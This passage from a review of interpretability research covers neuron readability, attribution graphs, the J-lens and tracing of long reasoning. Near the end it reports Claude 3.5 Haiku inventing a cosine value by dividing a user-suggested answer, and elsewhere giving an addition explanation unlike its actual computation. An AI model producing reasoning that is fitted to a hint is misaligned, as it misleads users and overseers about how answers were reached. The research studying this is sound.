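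The pieces account for nearly all the weights, but here too there is a remainder, because the few pieces that a person would examine for a given token don't account for all of the model's performance. The supposedly unneeded pieces also matter more than they should. A short search for damaging combinations of them changed the model's predictions moderately, and a search eight times as long made the predictions almost unrelated to the original ones. The researchers don't think the model needs to resist such searches completely, but they don't know how much resistance is enough.

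This uncertainty affects how simple an explanation looks. For a prompt that required a closing angle bracket, the researchers found 14 pieces that were enough to predict it with all other pieces switched off, but the prediction failed completely when they switched on the most damaging combination of the others. For a slightly shorter version of the prompt, an explanation chosen to withstand such combinations contained 162 pieces.

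## Examining neurons one at a time

Feature dictionaries and weight decompositions both describe a network using new units that researchers have to train, and both leave part of the network unexplained. Neurons need no extra training, and together they carry everything an MLP block computes. Researchers started with neurons, but most moved on when neurons seemed to make no sense. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, whose early work had helped persuade them to move on, argued that they had misread the evidence.

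### Why most researchers moved on

In 2020, Olah and colleagues described the most famous confusing neuron, which is in InceptionV1 and responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They also showed a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, which they interpreted as superposition. The network appeared to be storing the car feature across neurons that also responded to other things, so that later neurons could recover it. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer seemed easy to interpret.

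Language models seemed no better. In 2023 Cammarata started a project at OpenAI in which GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model with about 300,000 neurons. The team scored each description by how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activity from the description alone, much as researchers later scored labels for dictionary features. Cammarata recalls that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the team's most generous measure. That same year, Bricken and colleagues' rater scored neurons in their one-layer model for interpretability, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14.

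Even a simple neuron can get a low score if GPT-4 describes it badly, or describes it well but misjudges how strongly it responds to each word. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also seemed to have several unrelated functions. On closer inspection, it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the earlier text.

### Cammarata's new reading

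Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article about his essay. This contradicts the original analysis, which found no resemblance. The V shape would also have to explain why the neuron responds to cat legs. Researchers could settle the question by testing the neuron on plain drawings of V shapes, as the same team did with curves for curve detectors, and on images of cats and cars at angles that hide the V.

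Cammarata's objection to the car-and-dog circuit is easier to check, because it concerns the weights. If the network were storing the car among the dog neurons, some later neuron would have to use that combination to recover the car. He says no later neuron does this. The team showed no other circuit of this kind, and he never saw another or knows of anyone who has published one.

Cammarata also trained new versions of InceptionV1, using the kinds of design changes other researchers have made since 2014 to help the deeper layers of image networks learn. With the model's size and training data unchanged, he found that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He attributes the difficulty of interpreting the original model's later layers to a design that made them overflow, and to weak tools that made them look more disordered than they were. He judged for himself which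 neurons were easy to interpret, but he has put the network online for others to browse.

Cammarata trained the improved network at sizes that differed by a factor of 300 and found that neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for each kind. This was unexpected under superposition, because a network that combines unrelated things when it runs out of neurons should do so most when it is smallest.

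This result differs from the one in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, which packed five unrelated features into two dimensions. The toy features were random numbers with nothing in common, so no broader concept could cover them, whereas a network trained on photographs can learn one that covers both hatchbacks and saloons because they look much alike. The toy networks may therefore show what happens when features are unrelated, which could be rare in real data.

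Cammarata attributes most of the remaining untidiness to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron also starts responding to concepts related to the one it first detected, and then to concepts related to those. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily call it polysemantic. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with its original design, followed the least legible neurons he could find, and saw them gradually extend to related concepts.

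Watching a neuron develop during training is much better evidence than explaining it afterwards. Almost any two concepts can be linked by some chain of associations, so a researcher who starts from the finished neuron will usually find one. A harder test would be to predict which concept a half-trained neuron will respond to next. Even with a correct history, a person who sees the finished neuron activate still has to work out which of its concepts is responsible.

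Evidence about neurons also settles only part of the argument about superposition, because features could still overlap in the residual stream. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* criticizes researchers for often treating polysemantic neurons and superposition as the same thing.

### What the 90% figure counts

The most widely repeated number in Cammarata's essay comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of the model's "neuron poles" have one main job, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including the Chinese model Kimi K3.

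A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The ReLU neurons in InceptionV1 have only one pole, because they never output a negative number. Qwen and Llama models use a gated neuron, which takes two measurements of its input x and multiplies them:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)
what the neuron adds to the residual stream = activation × w

The weights g and u determine what the neuron responds to, and w is the fixed direction it writes. SiLU works as a gate, leaving large positive numbers almost unchanged and bringing very negative ones close to zero.

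| g · x | SiLU(g · x) | u · x | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 2.86 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | −0.14 | 2 | −0.3 |

In the first two rows the gate is open, and the neuron adds either 5.7w or −5.7w. These can have quite different effects on the rest of the model, so describing them separately is reasonable. But counting poles gives a more favourable figure than counting neurons. If each pole independently had a 90% chance of having one main job, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and some of those would have two different jobs, one for each sign.

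The percentages also depend on the cutoff below which the researcher ignores an activation. The Titanic neuron responds most strongly to the ship, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the period. If its activation were 10 for the ship, 4 for other voyages and 2 for steam engines, counting only activations above half the maximum would give the neuron one meaning, while counting everything above a tenth of the maximum would give it three related ones. Taking the top 1% of activations could give either answer, depending on how often the ship comes up in the text.

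A researcher also has to decide what counts as one job for a neuron. Cammarata mentions closely related idioms in two languages, which could count as one job or two. When he looked more closely at small samples and considered only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He warns against taking any such score too literally, and says he included one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

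This makes it hard to compare the 90% with the earlier figures. OpenAI's 1.7% came from a weaker model and a test in which a description had to predict how strongly a neuron activated. Bricken and colleagues' ratings considered weak activations as well as strong ones. Some of the improvement may be real, but nobody can tell how much without applying the same standard to both old and new models.

Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells tools for understanding and editing models, so the company benefits if people believe that models are readable. But the essay departs from some of what Goodfire had been promoting. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, the company's chief executive, Eric Ho, discussed "breakthrough results" in resolving superposition with sparse autoencoders, a step Cammarata now thinks researchers can mostly do without.

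### Testing the claim on a larger model

In November, Goodfire published a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each MLP block into many smaller blocks called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token.

The researchers first asked how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 activations in each layer's chosen experts (7.8%) and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

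This result isn't trivial, even though the researchers deleted only the weakest activations. If the activations followed a bell curve, the strongest 7.8% would account for only about 38% of the total squared activity, and deleting the rest would probably do serious damage. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study involving the research lab Transluce, reported a similar finding before Goodfire did. It reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders.

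A 2.9% rise in loss can mean a large drop in effective compute. A model with a loss of 2.0 would be left with about 32% of its effective compute, based on the same curve of loss against compute that was used for feature dictionaries. That is still better than the 10% for GPT-4's dictionary, even though Tigges and colleagues intervened in every layer rather than one. But the neurons they kept had their exact original activations, whereas a dictionary has to reconstruct activations, which is harder.

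The average could also hide large effects on a few tokens. One reason to worry about this comes from 2022, when Anthropic tried to make neurons more readable by training models with SoLU, a nonlinear function that encourages a model to represent each feature with its own neuron. The commentary *Anthropic's SoLU Softmax Linear Unit* describes a suspicion that features matching single neurons dominated these models whenever they were present, while features spread over many neurons had a large effect only when the others were absent. If ordinary models work like this, a researcher who studies strong activations will see the single-neuron features and may miss the rest.

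### How well the descriptions work

To find out what neurons do, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove each one's activation and which later neurons used its output. They grouped these small circuits into "modes", each with its own function. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. The majority of neurons had only one mode or one that was overwhelmingly important for the model's output. Some were genuinely polysemantic but had only a few modes. "The majority" is a weaker claim than Cammarata's 90%, though Cammarata defined a neuron's job differently.

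AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways.

- **Detection.** A judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would activate strongly in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the real values recovered 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the most that could be recovered.
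- **Writing new text.** The agents used descriptions to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Detection against random text is easy. Random passages rarely mention Colorado, so a judge given the description "places in the western United States" would do nearly as well as one given "Colorado". Passages about Utah would distinguish the two descriptions.

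A description with 95% accuracy may also be of little use for monitoring. Suppose a neuron activates strongly in one passage out of 10,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time, whether or not the passage strongly activates the neuron. In a million passages, the judge would pick out 95 of the 100 that do. It would also pick out about 50,000 that don't, so only about one in 500 of its predictions of strong activity would be correct.

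Simulation is much harder, because it requires using the description to predict how strong each activation is, and errors are weighted by how much they worsen the model's predictions. The 73% is therefore better evidence that the descriptions capture what the neurons contribute. But it covers only the strong activations, and even for those the descriptions are incomplete, since they leave 27% unaccounted for.

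Writing new text to fit a description would catch a mistake like labeling a unit "fish" when it responds to fingers, because pictures of fish without fingers would get very little response. A description that leads to a record activation must contain at least part of the real cause. It could still omit other things the neuron responds to, since one strong trigger is enough to pass the test.

All of these tests need a baseline to compare the scores with. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested so many regions that some matched by chance and did not correct for this. Méloux and colleagues warn that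 most interpretability methods can produce similarly plausible explanations for networks with random weights. Tigges and colleagues included random directions as a baseline when they studied the neurons' roles.

The choice of text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a LessWrong post, praises Goodfire's work but points out that interpretability is supposed to warn people about behaviour nobody has seen before. Explanations that work on familiar text may fail in those cases. The post suggests testing neurons on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, tokens known to make models behave strangely, system prompts, and attempts to get round a model's safety training. It also proposes that an explanation should, at a minimum, let us predict what the model will do better than we could by reading the prompt.

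### What neurons write

Most labels describe what makes a neuron activate. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what neurons add to the residual stream. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, so it offers some evidence from outside Goodfire.

This approach uses the fact that a neuron can be activated by many different inputs but always writes along the same direction, w, varying only in strength and sign. To translate that direction into words, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, a technique for finding the concepts that a model is ready to put into words.

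One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B shows why it matters to distinguish what activates a neuron from what it adds. It activates for a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Anyone who looked only at the inputs would probably call it polysemantic, and an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention the name John. But in both cases the neuron adds "John", which it does at its negative pole by adding −w.

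In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of activations or less. This doesn't conflict with Tigges and colleagues' finding that some neurons have several modes, because the figure is not a share of neurons. We can correctly predict a neuron's effect on the next word from the label "John", but we would have to look at other neurons to learn whether the model is dealing with computer security or the Bible.

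The J-lens can also miss part of what a neuron writes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the technique, describes the concepts the lens finds as a privileged set on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. If a neuron writes both a concept that has a name and something the model never puts into words, the lens may show only the first.

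Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another and found that a direction keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If this holds up, models will be considerably easier to study. Researchers had thought each layer might use its own code, which would have required them to translate every neuron's output separately for each later layer that uses it.

The researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person can still interpret them, but no single neuron contains the answer. This fits Yavuz's finding that separate groups of neurons can each change the same answer.

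### From one model to 23

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai, a group of researchers posting on LessWrong, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted the neurons it had to keep for each token.

In all four model families without separate experts, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

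| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The number matters more than the share for following a whole computation. A person who spent ten seconds on each of 286,000 neurons would need about 100 eight-hour days to examine those for a single token. An AI agent could work much faster, and most questions about a model's behaviour don't require looking at every neuron. Still, these results support part of the prediction that legibility fails at scale, because larger models have more to explain even if each piece stays readable.

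The increase may be steeper than the table suggests. A fixed percentage rise in loss is a looser limit for a stronger model, because further improvements take so much more compute. On the curve used earlier, a 2.9% rise in loss reduces a model's effective compute to 66% of its original value if the loss starts at 3.0, but to 32% if it starts at 2.0. Larger models usually have lower losses, so they would probably need more neurons than the table shows to keep the same share of their effective compute.

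inneratom-ai also found that the 7.8% in Goodfire's study leaves something out. The model has a shared expert that runs on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting its neurons, they had kept about 18% of those active on each token. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together and kept only the strongest, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same limit. That is still fairly sparse, and lower than the share for any Gemma 3 model.

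Neurons in mixture-of-experts models can look more selective than they are, because each neuron receives only the tokens that the router sends to its expert. If the router sends mostly legal text, the neuron will seem to specialise in law whatever its own weights do. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed.

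None of this tests whether each neuron has one main function, since a model could need 286,000 perfectly readable neurons for each token. inneratom-ai plans to test Cammarata's 90% figure next in a separate labelling study.

### Why estimates range from 90% to 0.01%

Cammarata's essay got a lot of attention outside the field. Landymore (2026) reported in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that a researcher at the company called it a "major moment in scientific history".

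Other researchers were much less impressed, according to *Media Monitor*. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic view of the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but thought it did not significantly change the big picture.

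Potts's criticism had some merit in October, when the evidence for language models consisted mainly of one company's preliminary audits. The studies by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap came out several weeks later, and "hunch" is now too harsh a word for the claim that many neurons are readable. The studies do less to resolve his complaint about the underlying problems.

By then, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had already shifted away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards directly solving problems that matter for making AI go well. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes this change. On this view, readable neurons are valuable only if they let researchers do something that probes and other existing tools don't. Shone and Dunlap (2026) have begun to test this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,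 Part 2*, using neurons to detect harmful text and steer models.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Cammarata counts poles, and includes a pole once someone can say what its main job is. Hilton is talking about a model's inner workings, and he can hardly mean the share of neurons that have been labelled. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, so 0.01% would be only about 130, and researchers have already labelled far more than that in open models.

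He more likely means something closer to Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition, which explained how the network gets from its inputs to an answer. Labels for single neurons are only the start of such an account. The 1.3 million neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model form nearly 900 billion pairs, and they influence one another through a residual stream that many neurons write to at once. Neuron labels also don't cover attention heads. So a researcher could correctly label 90% of the neurons and still be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer.

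Hilton's 0.01% is also harder to check than Cammarata's 90%, because there is no agreed unit for counting a model's inner workings. Hilton's figure is best read as "almost none". Another team can choose thresholds and repeat Cammarata's audit, though the result shifts with the thresholds. If the largest Gemma 3 model has two poles per neuron and 2–4% of them are not understood, the small share that Cammarata leaves unexplained still amounts to between 53,000 and 107,000 poles.

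Cammarata accepts some of the criticism. He told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far and that his findings were not a full solution. He also said it was an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. If they matter a lot, researchers will have to explain much more than the neurons they can label one at a time.

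## Tracing computations in large language models

To explain a particular answer, researchers have to follow how some parts of the model activate others. The best-known attempt in a large model is Anthropic's work on attribution graphs, published in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model.

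### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model arrived at one token of its output. Most of its nodes are features, and its arrows show how strongly each one contributed to later ones. Ameisen and colleagues build it in five steps:

1. They train a transcoder to replace the model's MLP blocks. It takes the same input as a block and learns to reproduce the block's output with only a few active features.
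2. They run the original model on a prompt, record where each attention head attends, and keep those patterns fixed.
3. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original block's, so that the combined system gives exactly the original answer on this prompt.
4. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and delete the parts that matter least.
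5. They change some of the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

A sparse autoencoder only describes the activations at one point in the model. A transcoder stands in for a computation, so researchers can follow a signal through it. Anthropic's version is a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. If a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the lists of feature activations at the first three layers, the substitute for the third block's output is:

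ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Each D is a table of learned directions. The cross-layer design shortens the graphs. With an ordinary transcoder at each layer, the graph for an analogy about capital cities contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced these to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may hide steps that the original model takes.

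Fixing the attention patterns keeps the arithmetic simple. A head that puts 80% of its attention on "Dallas" now always copies 80% of the signal it finds there, so the input to any feature is a plain sum of contributions:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two

Suppose a "Texas" feature gets input from a "Dallas" feature (activation 4, weight 0.5), a "state" feature (activation 2, weight 0.35), and an error term of 0.3. The total input is 2.0 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 3.0. The "Dallas" feature accounts for two thirds of it, and the error term is the tenth that remains unexplained.

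Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers have to prune the graph. The table shows the effect for one prompt that asks for an acronym. Completeness is roughly the share of important inputs that comes from features still in the graph.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers group related features by hand and draw a simpler diagram of the groups.

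### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate others that make the model name a capital. Both groups then activate features that make "Austin" more likely. Dallas also connects directly to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

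Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before testing the graph. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model gave the capitals of other states. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the two-step route, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce that answer. The same swap also worked for some places that aren't US states, but the researchers had to add those features more strongly.

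### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues asked a language model for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". They expected to find that the model, which writes one token at a time, began the line without a particular ending planned and chose a rhyme when it got there.

The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like" in the middle of that line, which set up a comparison with a starving rabbit. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Adding a feature for "green" could also change the ending, but only if they added it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 other poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" at that point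 made the model end its line with the chosen word 70% of the time.

Researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not always plan ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked features for some of the words.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers along parallel routes. For 36 + 59, one route estimates the size of the answer and activates a feature for sums near 92. Another works out the last digit and activates features for sums that end in 5. Together they favour 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

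In between are features that act like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9. The model needs them because it can't recognise a sum in one step. Any feature that reads the two numbers directly gets one contribution from each, so its inputs obey this rule:

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

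Interventions mostly supported this account. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, which has the correct tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. But reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6.

The same lookup feature was active in texts that don't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. Thus a label that researchers worked out from sums correctly predicted an effect in very different text.

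The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It described the method taught in schools, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the graph for its answer of 95 contained the same features for rough size and last digit as before, so the description is poor evidence of how the model adds. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process.

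Kantamneni and Tegmark describe addition in language models differently. They found representations consistent with the Clock algorithm, which small networks use for modular addition. Their account broadly agrees with that of Ameisen and colleagues, since in both the model combines the size of the sum with its remainders. But Ameisen and colleagues say their own features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

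### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues diagrammed a language model's computations and got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes and say that even those diagrams capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

One reason is that the transcoders are inaccurate. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the error was 11.5% with 10 million features. This difference somewhat supports the prediction that large models are not legible.

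Without error terms, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original 18-layer model on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had left out prompts on which the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the test was harder than average. Error terms guarantee that the replacement's output matches the original's on the prompt under study, so a graph's correct output is not evidence that the graph is right. In one case, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace how the model had recognised the request.

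The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to one token rather than another. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows only that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It leaves out the induction mechanism that found the name, even though researchers had already worked out that mechanism in small networks. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, without explaining how the model selected 1945 as the correct year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

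Inactive features can matter too. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model confidently makes something up, a researcher needs to know why these features were off, but an ordinary graph shows only features that were on.

The interventions are a limited check on the graph, because the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects before that layer have to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore gave most weight to changes in the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues also compared how the original model and the graph's version of it responded to the same changes. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over further layers.

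Finally, each graph covers one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that the model completes with the word "during", and found no feature that was active for all of them. Two graphs can therefore contain different features even if the model uses the same mechanism for both prompts, so researchers have to judge whether the mechanism is the same.

Researchers outside Anthropic can now check some of this. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making the graphs for open models. Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and Goodfire.

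### Tracing circuits through neurons

Transcoders take a lot of compute to train and introduce the error terms. Arora and colleagues at Transluce and Stanford University instead trace circuits through the model's own neurons. In work that Transluce first released in November 2025, they found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. For questions like the one about Dallas, they also found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the answer.

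These results suggest that the two-step route is not an artifact of the transcoder. They also conflict with Anthropic's earlier comparison, in which cross-layer transcoders substantially outperformed neurons on every measure. But in that comparison, Ameisen and colleagues set every neuron below a fixed threshold to zero, which is only one way to choose which neurons to keep. Someone still has to explain what each neuron in a circuit does, and when a small group of neurons controls an answer, other groups may be able to control it too.

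### Reading intermediate steps with the J-lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic took a different approach. Their J-lens lists the words that a model's activations make it more likely to say, either immediately or later. The J stands for Jacobian, a table of how much a small change in each input to a calculation changes each output. Here the input is the residual stream at one layer, h, and the output is the final state at the same token or a later one. The researchers average this table over 1,000 texts to get J, and then score each word in the vocabulary:

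score of a word = γ(word) · Jh

γ(word) is the vector the model uses to score that word at its last layer. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. Averaging over many texts shows what an activation generally leads the model to say, not just its effect in one sentence.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped how strongly the activations pointed along the directions for "spider" and "ant", leaving everything else unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

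They also found the model planning a rhyme. Before the model wrote the second line of a couplet, the J-lens listed "fight", and the line ended in "coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. Two methods have now found planned rhymes in different Claude models, so the result is less likely to come from a quirk of the transcoder.

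On 50 two-step questions, replacing the direction for the unspoken intermediate step with another gave the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swap might have changed the answer directly if the direction for an intermediate step such as "spider" contained a little of the direction for its answer, "8". To check this, the researchers also swapped the directions for the answers. Swapping the intermediate step worked at layers about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, as expected if the model uses that step to find the answer.

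The researchers also represented each unspoken step without using the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. The part of this representation that the J-lens could read accounted for about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping that part alone changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when they prevented that swap from affecting the readable part.

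Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a commentary on the research, proposes that a claimed internal concept should be identifiable, affect the model's behaviour, and play the same role in different contexts. The evidence is weakest for the third criterion. Swapping the concept of France for that of China correctly changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps, with particularly poor results for numbers.

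Much of what a model does also bypasses these directions. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and asked it to name a famous author in the passage's language. When they replaced the direction for Spanish with the one for French at the question's tokens, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the same swap. They call the readable part a "global workspace", after a theory of consciousness in which the brain shares a small amount of information with many processes at once. They take no position on whether the models have experiences, and the tracing results don't depend on the comparison to this theory.

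The J-lens shows intermediate results but not how the model calculates them. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it lists 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers of Opus 4.5. That sequence is easy to follow, but it doesn't show how the model doubles 21. The lens also works only with single tokens, so it would list "prompt" and "injection" separately without showing that they belong together. Some of its lists make no sense to the researchers, and most lists from the first third of the layers are unreadable.

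Anthropic invited commentaries from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, including one by Neel Nanda, who replicated some of the findings on an open model.

### Longer reasoning

Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which makes part of the process visible but the rest harder to trace. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token in Sonnet 4.5, except those for words the model was about to output. The model got much worse at maths problems when it had to answer directly, but the effect was considerably smaller when it could write out its steps. It seems to store intermediate results in the text when it can, so a researcher would have to trace the computation across tokens as well as layers.

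Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backward from a suggested answer. They gave it a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a person had got a final answer of 4. The model can't easily calculate this cosine, but it wrote that the value was 0.8. Their graph of the model's computation showed that it got this number by dividing the suggested answer by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's written reasoning consistently arrived at those instead. The graph showed how the model got its number, but not why it attended to the suggestion.

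Newer methods cover whole chains of reasoning, but they can show only which parts of the text affected the answer, not what the model computed from them. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses "attribution graph" in a different sense, for a graph whose nodes are the tokens of the prompt and the response. The influences on each token add up to 100%, and the method multiplies them along every path back to the prompt. If a line of the model's reasoning has 70% of the influence on an answer, and a price in the question has 60% of the influence on that line, the price has 42% of the influence on the answer through that path. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026) introduces a faster method, because existing ones become extremely slow on long responses and tend to attribute the answer to the model's own reasoning instead of the original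 input. Other researchers have a model rewrite its reasoning 100 times from a given sentence to find out which sentences change the final answer.

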